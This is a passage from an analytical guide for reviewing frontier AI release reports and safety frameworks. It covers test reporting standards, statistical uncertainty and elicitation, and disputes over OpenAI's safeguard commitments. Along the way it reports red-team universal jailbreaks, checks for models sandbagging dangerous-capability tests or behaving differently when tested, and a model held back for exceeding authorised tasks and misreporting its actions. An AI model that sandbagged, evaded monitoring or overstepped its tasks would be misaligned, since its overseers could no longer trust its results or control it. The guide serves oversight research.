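The Forum gives four criteria for singling out a risk. The model must make the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do. The harm must be severe and widespread. There must be a credible way for it to happen, even if it is unlikely. It must also happen too fast for the developer to respond, or be impossible to undo. The Forum adds that many developers have broader policies for other risks, and that separating out the extreme ones lets developers focus resources on them.

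OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies similar criteria but adds that a risk must be measurable. The risk must also be plausible, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement because they met these criteria. It placed others, including nuclear and radiological risks and a model's ability to copy itself, in a research category until it had better tests.

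There is a good case for this focus. A pathogen can't be recalled after release, whereas a company can correct a biased hiring tool after complaints, though too late for the applicants it rejected. Outsiders can also test for bias with ordinary access to a model, but testing whether it can help make nerve agents may require specialists and a version without refusals. It makes sense for developers to concentrate on what only they can test, and the same reasoning supports more reporting on energy and labour, because only they have the data.

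The requirement that a harm be fast or irreversible is more debatable. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and in a year its advice contributes to the death or serious injury of one in 100,000 of them. That is 5,000 people, comparable to the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. However, the harm happens gradually, so by the Forum's reasoning the developer has time to notice and respond, and ordinary risk management should be enough. This is reasonable only if the developer counts such cases and acts on the figures. Outsiders cannot check this unless it publishes them.

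Requiring a risk to be measurable is worse, because it can let a company exclude a risk on the grounds that no method exists to measure it. Companies decide which measurement methods to pay for, and they have less reason to develop a test for a risk that their framework already leaves out.

### Orphan risks

In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard argues that this kind of selection leaves important harms without an owner. Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. The paper builds on an earlier draft that Maynard produced with Fable 5, a tool from Anthropic, one of the companies under review.

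Its main example is persuasion, the use of models to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main risks, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit one meant to prevent specific severe harms. In May 2026, much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document that the company published to meet new legal requirements.

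Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the meantime, but regulators now influenced the list. Maynard credits both California and the EU, but the EU is the more likely cause, because its code lists harmful manipulation and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

Maynard argues that four filters determine whether a risk stays in a company's own framework: whether it can be measured, how severe it is, whether it can be audited, and how much addressing it would disadvantage the company against competitors. Maynard calls the difference between the company's list of risks and the regulators' list the "safety differential". A reviewer can find it by comparing the company's own framework with the document it wrote for regulators and marking every risk that appears only in the regulatory document.

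Calling persuasion an "orphan" overstates what happened. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these measures were real. But unlike the framework, they had no published threshold and no commitment to act on a particular result, so outsiders could no longer check whether a model had become too persuasive to release.

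Frontier reports do cover ordinary harms. Anthropic's September 2026 card has a chapter on them, and OpenAI's safety summary for GPT-6 Astra includes violence, fraud and protections for under-18s. Harms to people who never use the model are easier to miss. For example, no main chapter of Anthropic's card is devoted to energy use or data labellers, so a reviewer would have to search the introduction and appendix before marking either topic as absent.

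The focus on catastrophic risk is therefore easier to defend in a safety framework than in a whole release report. A company can reasonably reserve its strictest rules for the worst outcomes, but it should still publish who handles the remaining risks and how, even if it has only weak evidence about them. OpenAI's 2026 document includes manipulation and describes its methods for that risk as exploratory, so companies can disclose a risk before they have mature tests for it.

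### Who decided, and what happened before and after

Reports can also leave out how the company managed the release. A list of harms does not cover this, so the reviewer should add four subjects to it: who approved the release, who objected, how staff used the model beforehand, and how the company monitors it afterwards. Three sets of documents from October and November 2026 show what to look for.

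In its card for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI writes that "we determined" which capability thresholds the models had reached. This tells readers that the company made a formal judgement, but not who made it or whether those people agreed. Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon is vaguer. Its model card says the results of attacks by expert testers "satisfied required launch thresholds", which doesn't specify the thresholds or who applied them.

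The Gemini model card has only 14 pages, so a reviewer should look for the answers in the separate 217-page safety report, though even a report that long may not contain them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the longer document but complained that it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

**Dissent.** A published card is the company's agreed account, so it is unlikely to include objections. Cards for released models also cover only decisions that ended in approval, so the best evidence that someone can stop a release may come from a model that never came out. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave these reasons but did not say who raised them or whether anyone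 argued for release.

**Internal use.** When staff use a model before release, the product's usual safeguards against accidents are missing unless the company adds them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card includes a section on internal use that describes controls similar to those for outside customers.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also discusses internal use, but a card for one model can leave out a stronger one that staff are already using. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. According to thezvi, the estimate concerned a newer internal model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic was releasing. thezvi thought it still undermined the company's confidence that internal use of Mythos 5.2 was not accelerating its research. Whoever is right, a reviewer should ask which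 models staff were using on release day.

Help Net Security reports that in early testing on its products, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The figure is useful to customers whose harmless work the older filters interrupted. A reviewer would also want to know how many harmful requests got through, how the company counts them and at what number it would tighten the filters again. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which partly answers these questions but doesn't include a figure for actual use.

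Monitoring helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined published frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws into a description of how a typical frontier developer governs its own use of AI. They found plenty of detail on technical controls such as sandboxes and code review, but could find nobody named as responsible for four tasks: setting the policy on access, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents.

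Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have assigned these jobs internally. A composite of several developers cannot show that any one of them has failed to do so. But Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that the published rules let one named role temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, while no corresponding role could cut it back.

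## Checking the safety tests and the conclusions drawn from them

For the harms that a report covers, a reviewer has to check whether readers can interpret the test results and whether the developer's conclusion follows from them. A developer can do well on the first check and badly on the second. For example, it might describe a biology test in full and report that the model beat human experts, but then conclude without explanation that the model could not help a novice make a weapon.

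Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability need the closest checking. If such a claim is wrong, the developer will probably release the model without the safeguards that the capability calls for.

### Making a score interpretable

A score of 60% on a virology test means little to readers who don't know how hard the questions were, how well experts did or what help the model had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that readers need. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on drafts of the standard. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a developer earns one point for fully meeting a criterion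 and half a point for meeting only a stated minimum.

Three criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat. The developer should state who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and which ability would help them. It should state which scores would rule that ability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. It should also include a sample question and answer. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' example answers, the multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work, so a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model cannot give expert help with laboratory problems, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that it can.

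Nine criteria concern how the test works, such as how many questions it has, what form the answers take, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If the answers are free text, readers also need to know who graded them and how far the graders agreed. Some developers use another language model as the grader. It may give higher marks to answers from models of its own family, so the developer should disclose whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

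The next three criteria deal with elicitation. Readers need to know which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, which prompts and tools the testers used, and how much time and how many attempts they allowed. The developer should also report how many questions the model refused to answer. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to share it, and an attacker might find a way round a refusal.

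Another three criteria cover the model's results, including its average and best scores, the statistical uncertainty, and its scores under other test conditions. Five cover the comparison with people, usually experts. The developer should state how many experts took part, their qualifications, their time limit and their incentives. If it has no human comparison, it should explain why and offer a different comparison.

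The sample answers show why readers need all of these details together. In one, 15 experts average 62%. In another, an imaginary model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% when testers give it better supporting software and more time, and keep the best of five answers. If these figures came from the same test, a reader who saw only the 47.3% would think the model was well below expert level, even though a determined user who could recognise its best answers might get expert-level help.

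The last five criteria concern interpretation. The developer should state its conclusion, which tests the conclusion depends on, and what evidence would have changed it. It should also predict how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and disclose how much time its safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed. Several of these details, such as a threshold fixed before the test, belong to the release argument set out earlier.

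In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for what appears in the report. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores elsewhere, the developer has to repeat them in the report to earn the points. Like other disclosure scores, STREAM measures only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, and the developers published them before STREAM existed. The comparison therefore shows what the more open companies thought worth disclosing, and a low score does not mean that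 a company broke a rule.

For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately scored every relevant criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did so for Gemini, because time was short. All three then settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

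Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no more than 23 can apply to one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The three companies' reports had different gaps. Google published confidence intervals for its virology test but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more companies, and eight of those were fully met. Developers could therefore close many of the gaps by adopting one another's practices.

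None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: no developer included a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for a release decision, because readers cannot tell whether any result would have led the company to decide differently. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had internal ones, but neither explained how the results would combine to change its judgement.

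Leaving out a detail of the method can hide a real difference between models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI had the models pick the one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer on the list. When it tested both models this way, o1 scored 35% and the newer o3 scored 44%, about a quarter higher. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. The two formats used slightly different questions, so scores are directly comparable only within each format.

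OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. OpenAI had also disclosed the format it used, but it did not warn readers that the format might hide an improvement. It did give a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

Comparisons with experts can go wrong in the same way. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had answered in a harder format than Gemini, which made the model look better by comparison.

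Three reports on one subject cannot represent the whole industry. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They recommend repeating the exercise on newer models. A reviewer can do this for a single report, since the scoring rules are public.

### Small tests and repeated attempts

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues object that readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans, or whether they required a summary or technical detail. A test of 33 questions is also too short to settle a close case.

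Suppose a model answers 22 of the 33 questions correctly, or 67%, and its developer has said that a score of 80% would be a concern. The result looks comfortably below the threshold. But the questions are only a sample of those that the developer could have asked, so the score is an estimate. A rough 95% interval for it is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

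0.667 ± 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 / 33) = 0.667 ± 0.161

The interval runs from 51% to 83%, so the developer cannot rule out that the model would reach the 80% threshold on a much longer test of the same kind. A more accurate formula, the Wilson interval, gives about 50% to 80%, which puts the threshold at the upper edge. With 66 correct answers out of 99, the first formula would give 57% to 76%, and the developer would have a much better case that the model is below the threshold.

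Running the same 33 questions ten times would show the developer how much the model's answers vary from one run to the next, but not how the model would answer other questions. A reviewer should therefore check which of these two kinds of uncertainty a published interval covers.

The number of attempts can change a result even more. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in ailabwatch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at each task when testing their ability to do AI research. People using a model can often try again. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

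1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, also based on single attempts. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Stein-Perlman agreed with that reasoning and criticised the company for dropping the plan.

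The 65% figure is often an upper estimate, because attempts by the same model are rarely independent. Suppose a model always solves ten tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 90. It succeeds in 10% of attempts, but after ten attempts at each task it has still solved only 10% of them. A reviewer cannot tell from the average alone whether repeated attempts would solve more tasks, so the developer should publish results for both one attempt and several.

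Which result matters more depends on the threat. A hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and can easily try again, so the score over many attempts is the better guide. Someone following the model's instructions in a laboratory may need weeks to discover a mistake, so the score for one attempt is more relevant. When OpenAI tests whether attackers can get past GPT-6 Astra's refusals over a long conversation, it counts the model as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* of an attacker's attempts.

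### Weak elicitation

Besides allowing repeated attempts, elicitation involves giving a model good tools and instructions, and testers can underestimate a model if these are poor. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, and ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap may come from differences in scoring or equipment. However, Anthropic did not explain the gap, and Stein-Perlman suspected that its elicitation was worse than METR's.

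Meta had a larger problem with some of its cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its tests did not support it. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, so they show how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

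Similar doubts have come up in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 less restrictive biology filters than Claude Fable 5, partly because Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the size of its tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objected that no capable user would let the model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study costing $10,000. A user could give it clearer instructions or start again. If that is right, attackers could partly correct the weakness the study measured, and Anthropic should not have relied on that weakness to relax the filters.

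The biology results for Claude Mythos 5.2 have a related weakness. Participants reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to its products and the model's tools, and not necessarily to the model's abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but if the tools held the model back, its scores understate what it could do with better tools.

Anthropic, for example, admitted that weak elicitation undermined its confidence in a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi proposed assuming that future models have this ability. That is a sensible rule for reviewers too, who should treat a poorly elicited test as missing evidence rather than a low score.

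A model could also do badly on purpose. To check for this, Anthropic had an older model examine 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests of several versions of Opus 4.6, and researchers read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit case of Opus 4.6 holding back, but Anthropic acknowledged that they could easily have missed subtle cases. thezvi suggests comparing dangerous skills with related harmless ones. If a model improves sharply in ordinary biology but not in the biology of weapons, the reviewer should ask the developer why. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use.

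### Whether the conclusion follows

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that developers did not explain why their results showed that a model was safe, especially when the results looked strong. The table sets out the six cases.

| Developer and subject | Conclusion | Published evidence | What the developer did not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (o3) | Close to helping novices make known biological threats, but not yet there | One test near its maximum score; at or above expert level on the other three | Why these results fell short of the threshold, or what result would have reached it |
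| Google DeepMind, biology (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Does not consistently or completely help people through the key stages | Six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores | Whether the model was weaker than experts, or safe even if it was stronger |
| Anthropic, biology (Claude Sonnet 4) | Below the threshold for stronger safeguards | Many scores, with thresholds for several tests; weaker than Opus 4 | What most thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
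| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Not successful enough at professional-level hacking challenges | Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them | What percentage would have been enough |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | No dangerous capability | Fairly low scores | What its thresholds were |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Claude Opus 4) | No dangerous capability | Two of four network challenges solved; "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks | How well Opus 4 did on those networks, given that Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two |

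The gap in OpenAI's report is more serious than the one in Google's. Google's model scored low enough on the cybersecurity tests to make the company's conclusion plausible even without a threshold. But o3's biology scores suggested that it could be dangerous, so OpenAI needed a strong reason for concluding that o3 was below the threshold, and OpenAI gave none.

Anthropic's argument about Sonnet 4 had a logical flaw. The company repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, and a less capable model could still be dangerous.

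Reviewers can find other problems by comparing a report with the previous one. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that its LAB-Bench tests of biology skills had become too easy to support a rule-out claim. For Claude 4, it reported that the models scored below the threshold on these tests but did not repeat the warning, so someone who read only the second report would have trusted a result that Anthropic had stopped relying on.

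High scores do not prove that the developers were wrong. A model can beat experts at answering written questions and still fail to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Similarly, GPT-5.5 solved 96% of OpenAI's hacking challenges, but on a more open-ended test it did not produce a complete working attack on a real target by itself. thezvi thought the model was very good at separate, well-defined tasks and much weaker at planning how to combine them. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about o3 and biology. Stein-Perlman criticized it for not doing so, and that criticism stands whether or not o3 was dangerous.

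A developer could also argue that it weighs all the evidence together, so no single score is decisive. Reed and colleagues accept that this may be justified while the science is so uncertain. They suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and explain any later departure from it. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which an imaginary developer raises its risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. The conditions include the model beating the experts' average on two or more benchmarks, and testers getting past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. A rule like this lets the developer use its judgement, but outsiders can see when it has done so.

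### What has changed by late 2026

Some of this criticism no longer applies, because Anthropic and OpenAI now treat their strongest models as having reached some of these thresholds. For example, OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its High category for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, above the expert baseline of 36%. This score supports the classification instead of conflicting with it.

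The reports also give more of the context that Stein-Perlman wanted. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes the experts' average score on its virology image questions and the score Anthropic considers notable on two longer virology tasks. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra's refusals.

Rule-out claims now concern higher thresholds, but some of the old problems remain. In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for new types of weapon. Its evidence, quoted by thezvi, came from teams that used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 in one and 14 in the other said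 they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion, but the time saved counts against it. The company also described persistent failures of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was, which help explain why it gave more weight to the feasibility scores. thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Stein-Perlman had asked all three companies the same question 17 months earlier.

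A threshold defined in words can work better if it describes a result testers can try to produce. For example, OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold requires working attacks on many well-protected systems. GPT-5.5 failed to produce even one complete attack on a real target, so readers can see why OpenAI placed it below the threshold. They still have to decide whether OpenAI gave the model enough time and good enough tools.

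Developers also argue from comparisons between their own models. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing a very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying alignment properties. This reasoning is better than the comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 because Anthropic had judged the stronger model, Fable 5, acceptable.

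The argument has two weak points. First, if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it would repeat the mistake for Opus 5. Second, a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at one dangerous task. thezvi thought Opus 5 slightly better at virology than Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. A reviewer should therefore look for a comparison on each dangerous skill, and trace the comparisons back to the last model the developer assessed directly.

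Comparisons can also use the wrong earlier model. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses much more computing power for each answer, beside those for the ordinary versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but left out GPT-5.4 Pro. thezvi noted that readers could not tell how much of the Pro model's lead came from a better model and how much from the extra computing power.

### Tests that models max out

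When nearly every model gets close to full marks on a test, developers call the test saturated. It can no longer rule out a capability or measure how far a model's ability exceeds the level tested.

Developers have to keep replacing safety tests as models improve. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them, scoring at or near the maximum. On the newer test of hostile instructions hidden in other material, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. On a test of users trying to override higher-ranking instructions, it scored 99.99%.

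When success rates are close to 100%, failure rates are easier to interpret. The share of hidden attacks that worked fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. That is a large improvement against these attacks, but the company needs harder ones to find out how much further the model's resistance extends. OpenAI similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

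When models max out the tests for dangerous capabilities, developers have relied on the judgement of their own staff. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had maxed out most of the automated tests. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.6124, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled out the capability. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company went ahead on the basis of a staff survey.

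At first, 11 of the survey's 16 respondents thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher even after three months of improvements to its software and tools. Three thought it likely that the model could do so after those improvements, and two thought it already could. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that all of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

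Some of the five may well have misunderstood the question, since their other answers seemed inconsistent with their view. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers pointed towards danger, so the correction could move the result only towards safety. Some of the other 11 might also have changed their minds if asked. thezvi wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded people how important it was not to say yes. thezvi also objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not. To rule the capability out, Anthropic needed to know whether anyone thought there was a serious chance of it, such as 10%.

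thezvi still agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6. In July, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests for Opus 5 were fully saturated and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes", with no sign of a remedy. In November, thezvi used the same word for how the company judged the added risk from Mythos 5.2, while conceding that the method usually led to good decisions. These are one commentator's opinions, and thezvi's reviews of OpenAI have also been critical. The tests of GPT-5.5 were "all pretty thin", in thezvi's view, and the main reassurance came from the overall picture, including how users were reacting.

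Staff judgement is real evidence, because people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that a short test cannot measure. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 could not manage its own work for a week when faced with ordinary ambiguity, and that it did not understand the organisation's priorities. But these staff work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders cannot repeat their experience as they could repeat a test.

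A developer can make such a survey more convincing by publishing the exact questions, how it chose the respondents, and the answers they gave before any follow-up. It should also decide beforehand how many people would have to disagree to change the outcome. Anthropic's first count was five out of 16, and readers cannot tell whether that would have been enough.

### Withholding details of dangerous tests

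Developers have good reasons for keeping some test details secret. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous could point an attacker to a useful method, and a good answer would help them even more. Attackers could also use published methods for getting past a model's refusals. Publishing questions can spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers from their training data. Some elicitation methods are commercially valuable, but keeping them secret for that reason protects the company rather than the public.

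McCaslin and colleagues try to accommodate these concerns. A developer can black out the sensitive parts of a sample question, such as the name of the pathogen, and leave enough for readers to judge its difficulty. OpenAI published redacted material of this kind in a 2024 study of biological threats. One redacted question also gives future models much less to memorise than the full test.

Where redaction is not enough, the developer can show the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The third party then provides an attestation, a statement about what it saw, to include in the report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for details withheld on this basis, so developers could withhold them for safety without lowering their score. For example, an institute could confirm that it had read the testers' methods and that the methods followed best practice,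 without revealing them.

An attestation has to cover the specific detail that the report leaves out. For example, an institute that confirms it received the test questions has not confirmed that the elicitation was good. An attestation also loses one of the main benefits of publishing the method, which is that other researchers can spot mistakes the institute missed. Developers should therefore use attestations only for details that are too dangerous or sensitive to publish.

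Most of the information STREAM requires is not hazardous. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had 33 questions, that the experts had eight hours, or that the safety team had two weeks to consider the results. Safety concerns could partly explain two of the three omissions that Reed and colleagues emphasise, the missing sample questions and the missing elicitation details. They are a much weaker excuse for the third, which is the failure to state what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

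## Comparing the release with the developer's own safety rules

A developer's safety framework commits the developer to particular safeguards when tests show that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability. A reviewer can check whether the release report shows that the developer kept these commitments. Because the developer wrote the rules itself, it has little basis for objecting that an outsider has imposed an unrealistic standard.

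### Checking one promise at a time

The reviewer lists every promise that applies to the model under the version of the framework in force on release day. Some, such as the promise to publish the reasons for a release, apply to every major release. Others apply only once a model reaches a threshold.

The list should include exceptions. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The exception does not excuse a missing safeguard if OpenAI has not publicly acknowledged the change.

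Beside each promise, the reviewer copies the passage of the report that bears on it and adds one of three marks:

- **Met.** The developer describes doing what it promised.
- **Not met.** The developer's own account conflicts with the promise.
- **Undecidable.** The report contains too little information, or the promise is too vague for any information to settle the matter.

A reviewer who marks a promise as "met" is still relying on the developer's word. If the report doesn't say whether the developer kept a promise, the promise normally counts as "undecidable", because the developer may have done the work without describing it. It counts as "not met" only if the developer had promised to publish the missing information. The reviewer should also note whether a promise is undecidable because information is missing or because the promise is vague. The developer can supply missing information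 in a paragraph, but it would have to rewrite its framework to fix a vague promise.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its High rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company believed it had taken the lead in AI coding, one of the industry's most closely watched areas of competition. The company's safety rules in force at the time were version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025.

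OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A High model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. On the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

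The rating triggered four safeguard requirements, on top of OpenAI's general promise to publish its tests and reasoning.

| Promise | What OpenAI reported | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A general description of access controls, monitoring and security teams | Undecidable |
| Safeguards against misuse by customers | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account bans and identity checks, with test results | Met, but whether they are sufficient is undecidable |
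| Safeguards against misalignment when staff use the model on a large scale | Monitoring that OpenAI itself considers inadequate for this purpose | Disputed |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | A free security tool for some open-source projects and special access for verified defenders | Met |
| Publication of tests, safeguards and the reasons for release | A section on each | Met |

The framework calls for regular security checks by outside auditors, but OpenAI did not mention any in the card. The card's security passage refers to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", an older product, so OpenAI may have copied it from an earlier card. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch had wanted the company to specify which attackers it planned to withstand. Without that information, even a detailed list of controls would be hard to judge.

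OpenAI gave much more evidence about misuse. Its hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six. These are methods that get past the monitor on every kind of request. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, and it worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests when given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still considered the risk "sufficiently minimized", mainly because attackers would struggle to find such methods and would still face account monitoring. The framework requires a target for how well each safeguard must work. OpenAI published one for the first stage of its monitor but not for the second, so readers cannot tell whether these results met the company's own standard.

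### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The requirement on misalignment concerns a model that works against its developer from inside the company. In the framework's table of thresholds, one column describes the danger from a High model. The next column, on safeguards, requires High-standard protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition.

Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

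OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. The company said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

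The reply has some basis in the text. The column on dangers describes a model bypassing OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and a safeguard can reasonably be read as a response to the danger listed beside it. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the documents unambiguous. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's own case.

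An appendix to the framework supports the critics. It allows OpenAI to satisfy the misalignment requirement by using tests of long-range autonomy to show that a model cannot act on its own in the way the company fears. OpenAI therefore does not need an unwritten exemption for a model without that ability, because it can run the tests and record the result.

Either reading depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this. It used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

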